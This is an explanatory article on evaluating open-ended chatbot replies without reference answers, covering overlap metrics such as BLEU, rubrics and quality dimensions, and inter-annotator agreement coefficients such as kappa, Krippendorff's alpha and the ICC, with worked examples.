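# Evaluating open-ended dialogue agents without reference answers: rubrics, human annotation and agreement between annotators

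## Why a conversation has no single correct reply

Open-ended dialogue agents, such as the general-purpose chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, converse in natural language on tasks or topics where many different replies can be good. People who build or buy such an agent want to know how good its replies are and whether a new version is better than the old one. They could test an arithmetic program by comparing its outputs with answers prepared in advance, but conversation rarely has such answers. Instead, people or another language model read the replies and score them by written instructions.

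Suppose a user writes, "I failed my chemistry exam. I studied for weeks and I feel stupid." An agent could send back any of these:

- "I'm so sorry. You worked hard for that, and it must hurt."
- "Does your department offer a resit? Many let you try again within weeks."
- "One failed exam rarely sinks a whole degree. Which questions went badly?"

These replies are all good, but they have almost no words in common. The sympathetic reply and the resit reply share only "you", and the resit reply and the reply about the degree share only "a".

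Messages with more than one valid answer are common. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used a second model to sort short English messages that people had sent to the language model GPT-4 by whether they allow one valid answer or several. The model classified 26,070 messages, roughly three in four, as open-ended and 8,817 as closed-ended.

### No correct reply and no correct score

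An item is the thing evaluators score. It can be a single reply, a whole conversation or a pair of conversations; in the exam example, each reply is an item. A reference response is a reply written in advance that evaluators treat as the correct one and compare with a system's reply. A gold label is a score or category that evaluators treat as the true one for an item. They usually derive it from human judgments, often those of experts. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) stress in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that a gold label is only a proxy, since the truth behind it may be unknown or contested.

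Even when a message has many good replies, each reply can have a correct score on a particular question. For example, one of the replies above mentions a resit and the others don't, so every careful reader will score them the same way on whether they mention one. Readers can also have good reasons to disagree about a reply when the user's question has only one correct answer, as two readers may over whether a bare "Paris." is a friendly reply to "What is the capital of France?"

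Whether a correct score exists depends on the quality being rated and on how the instructions define it. Two annotators (people who score items) may disagree about whether the resit reply is empathetic without either being mistaken. One looks for words of sympathy and answers no, while the other thinks a distressed student mostly needs a way forward and answers yes. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls such a rating task indeterminate: many of its items have more than one "correct" rating, because the instructions are ambiguous or because people disagree on principle. The paper distinguishes this from two kinds of noise that look the same in the data, namely lapses of attention and arbitrary choices between two options that both seem reasonable when the form allows only one.

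Replies in open-ended conversation often seem to have no single true score. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 quality ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, for each of 750 replies, and the annotators often disagreed. Some of that spread is surely noise, but an evaluator who averages the 25 ratings and treats the result as a gold label assumes that each reply has a single true score.

### Scoring a reply by the words it shares with a reference

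For years dialogue researchers sidestepped human judgment by borrowing metrics from machine translation and automatic summarization. The best known is BLEU, short for Bilingual Evaluation Understudy. It measures how many of a reply's words and word sequences also occur in the reference response. The computation runs as follows:

1. Count the share of single words in the reply that occur in the reference. Call it p₁. A repeated word counts no more often than it appears in the reference.
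2. Do the same for pairs of adjacent words (p₂), and, if wanted, for runs of three and four.
3. Take the geometric mean of these shares.
4. Multiply by a brevity penalty, which is 1 if the reply is longer than the reference and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the length of the reference and c that of the reply.

BLEU-2 stops at pairs, so it equals the brevity penalty times √(p₁ × p₂). BLEU-4 goes up to runs of four words.

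Suppose the 12-word sympathetic reply is the reference, and punctuation and capitals are ignored. Of the resit reply's 13 words, only "you" occurs in the reference, so p₁ = 1/13, or about 0.08. None of the reply's word pairs match, so p₂ = 0 and BLEU-2 is 0. The reply about the degree scores 0 even on single words.

A faulty agent might answer, "I'm so glad. You worked hard for that!" Seven of its eight words match the reference, as do five of its seven pairs of adjacent words. The brevity penalty is e^(1 − 12/8), about 0.61, so the BLEU-2 score is 0.48, by far the highest of all the replies, even though this is the only cruel one.

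An invented example proves little about real data. In *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016) ran a test that few researchers had run, using casual exchanges on Twitter and technical support chats about the Ubuntu operating system. They took 20 conversations from each collection and gathered five candidate replies to each conversation: a random utterance, one reply from each of three dialogue systems of the time, and a reply by a human. Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department rated how appropriate each reply was, from 1 to 5. The researchers excluded two volunteers who agreed poorly with the rest.

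They then correlated the ratings with several metrics. Besides BLEU, these included METEOR, which also counts synonyms and paraphrases as matches, and ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that the reply and the reference share in the same order. Three other metrics used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words with similar uses, so a reply could score well without repeating the reference's words. The table gives Spearman correlations, where 1 means that the metric and people rank the replies identically and 0 means no relation.

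| Metric, compared with human ratings | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| METEOR | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Embeddings, average | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| Embeddings, greedy matching | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Embeddings, vector extrema | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| One half of the human raters against the other | 0.95 | 0.96 |

On Ubuntu, no metric had a statistically significant correlation with the human ratings. Correlations were higher on Twitter, but the one for BLEU-2 fell from 0.36 to 0.20 when Liu and colleagues removed punctuation and common function words such as "the". Part of that correlation therefore came from words and punctuation that carry little meaning. BLEU scores also dropped sharply when the reply and reference differed in length, while the human ratings barely changed.

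The study used only 100 replies per collection, so it could have missed a weak correlation on Ubuntu. The human figure of 0.95 also somewhat overstates how well people agree, because it compares the averages of two groups of about a dozen raters, and single raters agreed much less. Still, even a sample this small would have revealed a metric good enough to replace human raters.

### Why more references help only in part

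Writing several references and scoring each reply against the closest one improves automatic evaluation, but only to a point. For *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (2019), Gupta, Mehri and colleagues had crowdworkers (people recruited online without special expertise) add four references to each of 6,740 points in a set of everyday dialogues. The Spearman correlation of BLEU-2 with human ratings rose from 0.03 to 0.21. Human-written replies had scored below those of some dialogue systems when there was only one reference, but scored clearly highest with several, as they should. The gains levelled off at about eight references, with the correlation still low. *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (2022) attributes the difficulty to the very large number of valid replies, which makes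 it impractical to pick any finite set for comparison.

A recent result complicates this history. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used strong language models to write five references for each of 889 instructions from a website where users compare two chatbots' answers. With these references, BLEU picked the user's preferred answer 74.2% of the time. A reward model, which developers train on large amounts of human preference data for this task, did only slightly better (the paper gives both 75.6% and 77.6%). Reference quality mattered a good deal, as BLEU's agreement with users fell to 60.9% with a single reference from a small, weak model.

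So word overlap has some value when the references are good, but always picking the longer answer agreed with users 65.1% of the time, only nine points less than BLEU. References from language models may also be less varied than their number suggests. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and nearly all the answers fell into two clusters, a larger one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". A good but unusual reply could therefore differ as much from five such references as from one.

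### From a quality dimension to a system score

Evaluators who give up the reference need something else to connect an idea of quality with a number. What they use is a chain of steps, which the exam example can illustrate:

1. They name a quality dimension, one property on which they will score items. Here it might be supportiveness.
2. They write a rubric: instructions on what to score, on what scale, and what earns each score. A simple rubric might have two criteria, "the reply acknowledges how the user feels" and "the reply gives the user something to do next", each worth one point.
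3. Annotators apply the rubric to each item, or an LLM judge does, which is a large language model prompted to score replies.
4. Several annotators score the same items, and the evaluators compute an agreement coefficient, a number for how far the scores match, usually after allowing for chance.
5. They combine the scores, across annotators and then across items, into one score for the system.

Under this rubric the sympathetic reply and the resit reply get one point each, for opposite reasons. If the evaluators doubled the weight of the criterion about feelings, the sympathetic reply would win. The replies themselves don't determine the right weighting, so someone still has to decide what a good reply is, as the writer of a reference answer once did. With a rubric, however, others can read that decision and object to it.

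The chain is a special case of how social scientists measure concepts like democracy or ideology. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe four levels: a broad concept with all its meanings, an explicit definition that narrows it, the instruments that apply the definition (annotation guidelines, scoring rules, ways of combining scores), and the resulting measurements. They object that AI researchers tend to go straight from the broad concept to the instruments. Their example is a pair of stereotype benchmarks whose crowdworkers had only a loose definition and had to decide for themselves whether a factually true generalization counts as a stereotype. In the exam example, skipping the definition would mean asking annotators "How supportive is this reply, from 1 to 5?" and leaving each of them to guess whether practical help counts as support.

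The choice of test messages also matters. If they all come from distressed students, the final score measures how well the system responds to such students, and it may be a poor guide to how well the system helps someone plan a holiday.

### Reliability and validity

Evaluators cannot observe supportiveness directly, as they can height, so they cannot check a score against its true value. Instead, they assess the score's reliability and validity. Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement, with the same or other annotators, gives the same result. Validity is the degree to which a score measures the quality its users take it to measure.

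Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, explain the underlying model with a person's height. Each reading equals the true height plus an error:

reading = true value + error

The average of many readings approaches the true value if the errors scatter evenly around zero, but not if they mostly go in one direction. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of the heights people report on dating websites, which both men and women overstate, men by more. Similarly, adding more annotators averages out their individual mistakes but doesn't remove errors they all share.

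A measure can therefore be very reliable but not valid. The embedding average in the table above, for example, is a fixed calculation, so it always gives the same number for the same replies. Liu and colleagues report that on the Ubuntu chats it gave one system 0.650 and a simpler one 0.571, each with a margin of error of only 0.003. A researcher who saw only these scores would have declared the first system better. Yet the metric had no detectable relation to people's judgments of individual replies.

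Human ratings tend to have the opposite weakness. Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, consider it highly valid to have people talk with a system and then rate the conversation, but warn that reliability "unfortunately cannot be assumed". This is why the chain includes an agreement check. However, annotators can agree because they all misread the concept in the same way, a limit that Harvey and colleagues regard as widely ignored. If every annotator took "supportive" to mean "says sorry", they would all agree that the resit reply fails.

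## Which qualities evaluators score

Researchers must choose which qualities of a reply annotators will score, and their choices vary widely. In *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation*, Finch and Choi (2020) reviewed 20 papers on open-ended dialogue agents and found 21 differently named dimensions, 11 of which appeared in only one paper. Some names were synonyms, and others were misleading, such as "consistency" in a paper that defined it as whether a reply is fluent and grammatical. Papers that shared a dimension often used different scales. Nine papers scored fluency, on scales of 0 to 2, 0 to 3, 1 to 5 or 1 to 10.

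Finch and Choi compared the definition given for each name on the list and merged the names into eight dimensions. The right-hand column below gives invented examples of bad replies to the student who failed a chemistry exam.

| Dimension | What earns a high score | A failure |
|---|---|---|
| Grammaticality | No errors of grammar or meaning | "You has worked hard." |
| Relevance | Replies stay on the topic of the preceding messages | "Autumn is my favourite season." |
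| Informativeness | Replies contain information specific to this conversation | "I see." |
| Emotion understanding | Replies recognise the user's emotional state and react appropriately | "Great news!" |
| Engagingness | Replies engage the user and serve the goals the user implies | "Noted. Next question?" |
| Consistency | Replies don't contradict what is known about the system | The agent mentions its chemistry degree and later denies having one |
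| Proactivity | Replies move the conversation to other topics at suitable moments | The agent repeats its sympathy ten times and raises nothing else |
| Quality | The conversation is good and satisfying overall | Any of the above, depending on the annotator |

Evaluators need more than one reply to judge several of these qualities. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT* (2020) therefore uses one list of eight qualities for single replies and another of ten for whole conversations.

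Finch and Choi's list condenses the qualities researchers had measured, which may not be the ones people value. Participants in *What Makes a Good Conversation?* (2019) named common ground, trust, active listening and humour, whose importance depended on the purpose of the conversation and the partner. The table has no rows for trust, humour or factual correctness. Finch and Choi left out factual correctness because it applied only to systems built to convey knowledge. That was reasonable for the chatbots of 2020, but people now routinely ask general-purpose chatbots for facts, so an evaluator today would probably include it.

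### Google's two questions

A much shorter list is also possible. To evaluate Google's chatbot Meena, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, asked crowdworkers only two questions about each reply. Does it make sense in context? If so, is it specific to that context? If someone says "I love tennis", then "That's nice" makes sense but isn't specific, because it would fit dozens of other remarks. The system's score is the average of two percentages:

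sensibleness and specificity average = (% sensible + % specific) / 2

The second question, whether a reply is specific, is meant to catch evasive systems. Adiwardana and colleagues built a trivial bot that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Crowdworkers judged 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for the dialogue model DialoGPT. But they judged none of the bot's replies specific, compared with 39% of DialoGPT's, so DialoGPT correctly ranked higher on the combined score, 51% to 35%.

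The researchers asked only two questions because, in pilot studies, further ones added no information and more subjective ones lowered agreement. The "makes sense" question is broad, since crowdworkers were told to reject anything confusing, illogical, out of context or factually wrong, but neither question covers emotion. XiaoIce, a Mandarin chatbot designed for long-term engagement and empathy, scored only 31%, compared with 79% for the full version of Meena and 86% for people, although the volunteers who chatted with XiaoIce reported that it displayed empathy and personality. The test was also somewhat unfair to XiaoIce because most volunteers shared one account and used a limited version, but a better setup would still have given empathy no weight in the score.

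### One name for several properties

A short list of qualities helps only if everyone means the same thing by each one. In *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020) examined 165 papers published at two language generation conferences between 2000 and 2019. Only 21 dealt with dialogue, but the rest also evaluated text that has no single correct answer. Together, all 165 papers contained 478 evaluations of individual qualities.

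The papers used 204 different names for the qualities they scored, which Howcroft and colleagues reduced to 71 distinct criteria by working out what each evaluation had measured. This was often hard because the papers didn't define the quality in 279 of the 478 cases (58%) and didn't report the question put to annotators in 311 (65%). "Fluency" had 15 different meanings or combinations of meanings, including grammaticality, readability and likeness to human writing, so two papers that report fluency scores may have measured different things. "Readability" had ten meanings and "coherence" eight.

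These counts are rough, and another team might have arrived at 60 criteria or 90. In a test on ten papers, the nine researchers who did the sorting barely agreed on which criterion an evaluation belonged to. Their agreement coefficient was 0.12, where 0 means chance and 1 means full agreement, and the five who agreed best reached 0.25. If specialists can't agree on what a paper measured, its other readers probably can't tell from the text either.

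Howcroft and colleagues also found 50 cases in which a question mixed several criteria, such as "how grammatical and readable is this text?" An annotator who finds a text readable but ungrammatical has to decide which matters more, and others may decide differently.

### Overall quality, humanness and enjoyment

A question about overall quality deliberately lets annotators decide how much each quality matters. *USR* (2020) asked annotators to score a reply's separate qualities, then give an overall impression "given your answers above". This overall score can reflect qualities that weren't scored separately, which a sum of the separate scores cannot do. But a low overall score doesn't show developers what to fix, and two annotators can give the same score for unrelated reasons.

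*What makes a good conversation?* (See et al., 2019) showed that it matters whether evaluators score humanness or engagingness, which researchers have also treated as largely interchangeable measures of overall quality. The study compared 28 versions of a chatbot that differed in how much they repeated themselves, how rare their words were, how closely they followed the partner's last message and how often they asked questions. More than 100 crowdworkers tried each version. Each played an assigned character, chatted for six turns and then answered eight multiple-choice questions. The engagingness question was "How much did you enjoy talking to this user?" and the humanness question was "Do you think this user is a bot or a human?" Other crowdworkers answered the same questions after chatting with a person.

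| Mean score, from 1 to 4 | Engagingness | Humanness |
|---|---|---|
| Most engaging chatbot | 3.07 | 2.42 |
| People | 3.31 | 3.40 |
| Most engaging chatbot, adjusted for differences between annotators | 2.99 | 2.35 |
| People, adjusted likewise | 3.04 | 3.35 |

After the adjustment, people enjoyed talking to the best chatbot almost as much as to another person, but they could mostly tell it was a chatbot. The two qualities are somewhat related, since the simplest version of the chatbot scored poorly on both enjoyment and humanness (2.31 and 1.78 before adjustment). But a team that wanted an enjoyable agent and measured humanness instead would have rejected a version that had nearly reached its goal.

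### The halo effect

Crowdworkers in this study could answer two questions separately, but annotators can't always do so. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) defines a halo effect as an annotator's overall impression of something influencing the scores on specific dimensions. For example, an annotator who likes a warm, witty agent may also give it higher scores for grammar and relevance.

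A small calculation shows how much this can distort the data. Suppose each score is the sum of two parts:

score = judgment of the dimension + general impression

Suppose also that the judgments of relevance and informativeness are unrelated to each other and to the general impression, that each has a variance (a measure of spread) of 1, and that the general impression has a variance of 4. The correlation between the two scores is then the shared variance divided by the total variance of each score, 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. The scores would be strongly correlated even though the two judgments are unrelated. If eight dimensions were scored this way, all eight scores would mostly measure the general impression, and a chart of them would show little about the system's strengths and weaknesses.

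A high correlation doesn't prove a halo effect, though, because a well-built agent may be good at everything. In Finch and Choi's study, one of the two researchers acted as the expert and scored 100 conversations on all eight dimensions. The expert's average relevance score rose from 1.94 in conversations the expert rated 1 overall to 3.89 in those rated 4. Grouped by the users' overall ratings instead, the same relevance scores rose only from 2.20 to 3.40. A halo effect could explain this difference, but the expert may also care more about relevance than users do.

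Evaluators can reduce the risk by collecting the scores separately. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) reports on a competition for systems that turn structured data into sentences. Crowdworkers rated naturalness without seeing the data, so errors of content could not lower their scores. *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (2020) found that anchoring, the influence of a previously shown number or text on a rating, was somewhat stronger when participants rated two qualities together than when each had its own screen.

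### The participant and the reader

See and colleagues asked people about their experience of conversations they had just had. More often, annotators judge transcripts of conversations between other people and a system. Of the 16 papers in Finch and Choi's survey that scored named dimensions, only two had annotators talk to the system themselves.

The largest early collection of participants' ratings comes from the Alexa Prize, a competition in which university teams build chatbots for users of Amazon's voice assistant. *On Evaluating and Comparing Conversational Agents* (Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues, 2017) reports that each user was asked at the end of a conversation, "how do you feel about speaking with this socialbot again?", and answered with one to five stars. Hundreds of thousands of ratings averaged 3.0 but varied widely (standard deviation 1.5), partly because some users expected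 accurate answers and others wanted a friendly listener. More than 2,000 recruited users rated their own conversations specifically for engagement and gave an average of 2.4. The two groups still largely agreed on which chatbots were better, with a correlation of at least 0.90 between the chatbots' average ratings.

For a single conversation, however, a reader's score is a poor substitute for the participant's. Finch and Choi's expert scored 100 conversations from a later round of the Alexa Prize, 20 for each star rating given by users. On overall quality, the agreement coefficient between the expert and the users was 0.13, or 0.22 when the researchers reduced the scale to low and high. The expert gave the lowest score to 36 conversations and the highest to three. A panel might have come closer to the users' ratings than this one expert did. But *Online vs Offline* (2024), which compares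 both kinds of rating for empathetic chatbots, also concludes that third-party assessments don't mirror users' experiences.

Agreement was higher on a narrower question. In *Towards Credible Human Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialog Systems Using Interactive Setup* (Liu, Lange and colleagues, 2023), participants marked which of the offered replies were appropriate as they chatted. Expert readers later did the same for 60 of the conversations and agreed moderately with the participants (0.44 to 0.51).

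This difference makes sense because participants and readers can observe different things. A reader can judge grammar and most contradictions from the transcript, and a patient one may spot contradictions more easily than a user in mid-conversation. Readers need the whole conversation, though, because a single reply to a fixed opening doesn't show whether the agent repeats itself, forgets what the user told it or recovers from a misunderstanding. They can only guess at the participant's enjoyment and satisfaction. Emotion understanding falls in between, since a reader can check whether a reply acknowledges the student's disappointment, but only the student knows whether they felt understood.

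Participants can misjudge how much a model helped them, even when their ratings accurately record how helpful it felt. In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022), people solved crossword puzzles with the help of one of several language models and then rated how helpful it had been. They clearly preferred one model, TextDavinci, but it significantly improved their accuracy on only one of five puzzles, and on another they did worse with it. The researchers suspect that fluent, confident misinformation seemed helpful.

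### When a dimension deserves a place

One test of a proposed dimension is whether people who didn't write its definition can apply it. See and colleagues asked crowdworkers "How interesting or boring did you find this conversation?" and were surprised that a version of their chatbot that used rarer words scored barely higher than the baseline (3.06 against 2.96). They suspected that some crowdworkers had rated the get-to-know-you task instead of the chatbot. When they showed new crowdworkers two conversations and asked which speaker was more interesting, 84% chose the version with rarer words.

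A dimension should also add information that the others don't provide, but researchers seldom check this. *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) reviewed 13 earlier studies of human evaluation methods and found only one that had analysed whether its measures were distinct. The halo effect makes the results of this check harder to interpret, so it works best when different annotators score different dimensions.

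Finally, the dimension should be related to something that matters, such as whether users are satisfied or come back. Finch and colleagues tested which of their labels predicted ratings of overall quality. If the same annotator supplies both scores, a halo effect can create the relation, so the overall rating should come from someone else, ideally the user. A dimension may still be worth scoring when no relation appears. Finch and Choi could not tell whether emotion understanding affects quality, because their chatbot didn't attempt it and scored close to 1 throughout. An evaluator of the crossword helpers would also need to score correctness even if it didn't affect users' ratings, because satisfaction isn't the only thing that matters.

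## How agreement between annotators is measured

After choosing which dimensions to score, evaluators ask at least two annotators to score the same replies, then compare their scores. The simplest comparison is raw agreement, the share of replies on which two annotators give the same answer. If they answer "Does the reply acknowledge how the user feels?" for 100 replies and match on 85, raw agreement is 85%.

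Some of those matches happen by chance. Artstein and Poesio (2008) point out in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that two people who pick answers at random agree on half the items when there are two options, but on only a third when there are three. Chance matches also become more common when annotators choose one option far more often than the others. Whether 85% agreement is impressive or worthless therefore depends on the number of options and how often annotators choose each one.

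### Kappa and chance

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, allows for luck when two annotators sort items into categories. Call raw agreement Ao and the agreement expected by chance Ae. The annotators could have achieved at most 1 − Ae beyond chance, and they did achieve Ao − Ae. Kappa is the share of the possible agreement that they achieved:

κ = (Ao − Ae) / (1 − Ae)

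A chance-corrected agreement coefficient is 1 when the annotators always agree, 0 when they agree exactly as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often than that.

To estimate Ae, Cohen imagined annotators who say "yes" as often as the real ones did but pay no attention to the reply. Suppose the first annotator says "yes" to 47 of the 100 replies and the second to 48. By chance, both would say "yes" to 0.47 × 0.48 of the replies and both would say "no" to 0.53 × 0.52 of them. These add up to Ae = 0.501, so κ = (0.85 − 0.501) / (1 − 0.501) = 0.70.

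Suppose the same two people also mark whether each reply contradicts something the agent said earlier. Few replies do, and the two people again disagree on 15.

| Question | Both yes | Both no | Only first yes | Only second yes | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges feelings? | 40 | 45 | 7 | 8 | 85% | 50.1% | 0.70 |
| Contradicts itself? | 2 | 83 | 7 | 8 | 85% | 82.8% | 0.13 |

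On the second question, one annotator says "yes" only 9 times and the other only 10, so the agreement expected by chance is Ae = 0.09 × 0.10 + 0.91 × 0.90 = 0.828. The observed agreement of 0.85 is only slightly higher, so κ = (0.85 − 0.828) / (1 − 0.828) = 0.13.

### When one answer is rare

This fall in kappa is called the prevalence effect, and statisticians disagree about whether it is a defect in the measure. Critics call it a paradox that kappa can be low when raw agreement is high. In this example, the annotators disagreed equally often on both questions, and nothing suggests they were less careful on the second.

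Defenders of kappa can point out that both annotators reported a contradiction in only 2 of the 17 replies where at least one did. A developer who wanted to fix self-contradictory replies would get two very different lists from these two people. The 83 replies that both passed are little evidence of whether they can recognise a contradiction, because two people who almost always answer "no" will match on most replies anyway.

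One response to the paradox is AC1, a coefficient that the statistician Kilem Gwet proposed in 2001. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, describes it as more stable than kappa when one category dominates. AC1 uses the same formula as kappa with a different estimate of chance. For a yes-or-no question,

Ae = 2p(1 − p)

where p is the average share of "yes" answers. This estimate is highest when the answers split evenly and approaches zero when one answer is rare. AC1 is 0.70 for the question about feelings, the same as kappa, but 0.82 for the question about contradictions.

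That stability also means AC1 can be high when annotators agree only by chance. In an example from Artstein and Poesio, two annotators each give the rarer answer 5% of the time. If they answered at random at these rates, they would still agree on 90.5% of items. Kappa would correctly be 0, but AC1 would be about 0.90. A high AC1 is therefore weak evidence that annotators can recognise a rare property, and kappa is the better guide when the rare answer is the one that matters.

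Evaluators can also report agreement on each answer separately. For "yes", this is twice the number of items both annotators marked "yes", divided by the total number of "yes" answers from both annotators, or 4/19 = 0.21 for the contradictions. The figure for "no" is 166/181 = 0.92. A single coefficient would not show that agreement is low for "yes" and high for "no".

### Ordered scales

Ordinary kappa counts every disagreement equally. On a scale from 1 to 5, two annotators who give a reply 4 and 5 disagree as much as two who give it 1 and 5. Weighted kappa, which Cohen published in 1968, corrects this by giving larger gaps more weight. In the quadratic version, the weight is the square of the gap:

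κw = 1 − Σ(i − j)²oᵢⱼ / Σ(i − j)²eᵢⱼ

Here oᵢⱼ is the share of items that the first annotator scored i and the second scored j. The share expected by chance, eᵢⱼ, is the first annotator's frequency of i times the second's frequency of j. A gap of one point counts 1 and a gap of four points counts 16, so a few extreme disagreements can lower the result more than many small ones. Squaring the gap also gives the step from 1 to 2 the same weight as the step from 4 to 5, though annotators may not see the two steps as equal. Like ordinary kappa, the coefficient applies to two annotators who have scored the same items.

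### Many annotators and missing scores

Crowdworkers often score a handful of replies each, so few pairs of them have enough replies in common for kappa. Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff, works with any number of annotators and doesn't require each of them to score every item. It compares two amounts of disagreement:

α = 1 − Do / De

For numerical scores, the observed disagreement Do is the average squared difference between two annotators' scores for the same reply. The expected disagreement De is the average squared difference between any two scores in the data, whichever replies they belong to. Alpha is therefore 1 when annotators always agree, and 0 when two scores for the same reply differ as much, on average, as any two scores in the data.

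Missing scores are not a problem, because the calculation of Do uses every reply with at least two scores and leaves out those with only one. A reply with three scores contributes three pairs, and a reply with two scores contributes one. The calculation weights each reply by its number of scores.

Alpha also works for unordered categories if the squared difference gives way to a distance of 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. The result is nearly the same as Fleiss' kappa, another common coefficient for groups of annotators. Artstein and Poesio value this flexibility but warn that it makes alphas harder to interpret, since different distance measures give different values for the same scores. A paper that reports an alpha should therefore state which distance measure it used.

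### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, suits scores on a numerical scale. James notes that it is well established in psychology and medicine but less common in language research. It divides the variance of the scores into three parts: real differences between items (σ²ᵢ), differences in severity between annotators (σ²ₐ), and everything else (σ²ₑ), such as lapses and personal reactions to particular replies. The version called ICC(2,1) is the share that comes from the items:

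ICC(2,1) = σ²ᵢ / (σ²ᵢ + σ²ₐ + σ²ₑ)

The "2" refers to a model that treats the annotators as a random sample from a larger pool, and the "1" means that the result describes one annotator's scores. An evaluator who averages the scores of k annotators needs ICC(2,k) instead:

ICC(2,k) = σ²ᵢ / (σ²ᵢ + (σ²ₐ + σ²ₑ)/k)

Averaging ratings shrinks the variance that comes from annotators, so ICC(2,k) is higher than ICC(2,1) unless agreement is perfect or absent. A reader who sees only "ICC = 0.80" can't tell whether individual annotators agreed well or whether the evaluators averaged ratings from many annotators who didn't.

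### Strict and lenient annotators

All these coefficients fall when one annotator is consistently stricter than another, even if the two rank the replies identically. Suppose a strict annotator gives five replies the scores 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3. The table shows how the coefficients change when a second annotator gives the same scores, or makes every score one or two points higher.

| Second annotator's scores | Rank correlation | Weighted κ | α | ICC(2,1) |
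|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One point higher | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Two points higher | 1.00 | 0.22 | −0.15 | 0.26 |

In the last row, the two scores for each reply differ by two points, so Do is 4. The average squared difference between any two of the ten scores is only 3.47, which makes α = 1 − 4/3.47 = −0.15. With many replies and two annotators whose scores differ only by a constant gap, alpha is negative when that gap is more than twice the standard deviation of either annotator's scores. Negative alphas occur in practice, even among psychiatrists judging chatbots' replies, but they can have causes other than differences in severity.

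Weighted kappa stays positive because it makes more allowance than alpha for a steady gap in severity between annotators. As Artstein and Poesio explain, kappa-style coefficients estimate chance agreement for the particular annotators who supplied the scores, based on each one's scoring habits. Alpha pools everyone's scores and estimates chance agreement for arbitrary annotators. Kappa therefore counts more of the steady gap as expected disagreement.

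Pearson, a publisher of psychological tests, warns against reporting correlations in place of the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). In its example, ten sets of scores all correlate perfectly with a first set but match it less and less closely, and ICC(2,1) falls from 0.95 for the closest set to 0.15 for the most distant. Evaluators who report both coefficients can tell whether annotators differ in severity or in ranking, which neither coefficient shows alone.

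### Averaging several annotators

The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how much reliability rises when evaluators average k annotators' scores:

Rₖ = kR₁ / (1 + (k − 1)R₁)

R₁ is the reliability of one annotator's scores, and Rₖ is the reliability of the average of k annotators' scores. When R₁ is 0.25, Rₖ is 0.40 for two annotators, 0.63 for five and 0.80 for twelve, so each added annotator raises reliability by less than the one before.

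Averaging ratings can hide disagreement between individual annotators. In Liu and colleagues' Twitter study, the correlation between the two halves of the annotators was 0.95, but applying the formula in reverse gives only about 0.6 between two single annotators. The formula assumes that annotators' errors are independent, so it doesn't account for misunderstandings they all share.

### Where the thresholds come from

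Three sets of thresholds are commonly used to judge whether a coefficient is high enough. The biostatisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed verbal labels for kappa in 1977. Krippendorff gave his cutoffs in a 1980 textbook on content analysis, the systematic coding of material such as news reports. In 1994, the psychologist Domenic Cicchetti published guidelines for judging psychological tests, and people apply these guidelines to both kappa and the ICC.

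| Proposed by | Bands |
|---|---|
| Landis and Koch | Below 0 poor; 0 to 0.20 slight; 0.21 to 0.40 fair; 0.41 to 0.60 moderate; 0.61 to 0.80 substantial; above 0.80 almost perfect |
| Krippendorff | Below 0.667 discard; 0.667 to 0.80 tentative conclusions only; 0.80 and above good |
| Cicchetti | Below 0.40 poor; 0.40 to 0.59 fair; 0.60 to 0.74 good; 0.75 and above excellent |

Landis and Koch would call a coefficient of 0.62 "substantial" and Cicchetti would call it "good", but Krippendorff would discard the data. None of these boundaries came from a theory or an experiment. Landis and Koch called their divisions arbitrary. Artstein and Poesio describe Krippendorff's original account of the 0.667 boundary as "highly tentative and cautious", and Krippendorff later wrote that even 0.80 "is a pretty low standard". Language researchers adopted Krippendorff's scale after a 1996 paper by the linguist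 Jean Carletta, who left open whether the field could reach such levels.

A single threshold can't suit every task, because agreement coefficients depend on more than the annotators' skill. Suppose two annotators each pick the correct category 85% of the time and otherwise choose at random among the wrong ones. If the categories are equally common, kappa is 0.49 with two categories and 0.69 with ten, so the same skill would be rated "moderate" in one study and "substantial" in another.

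The ICC also depends on which replies are rated. If annotators' errors have a variance of 0.75 and the replies differ little in quality, with a variance of 0.25, the ICC is 0.25. Adding some terrible and some excellent replies could raise the variance between replies to 2.25 and the ICC to 0.75, or from "poor" to "excellent", although the annotators haven't improved. A low coefficient can therefore mean that there are no reliable differences between the texts to detect, as the survey *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) notes.

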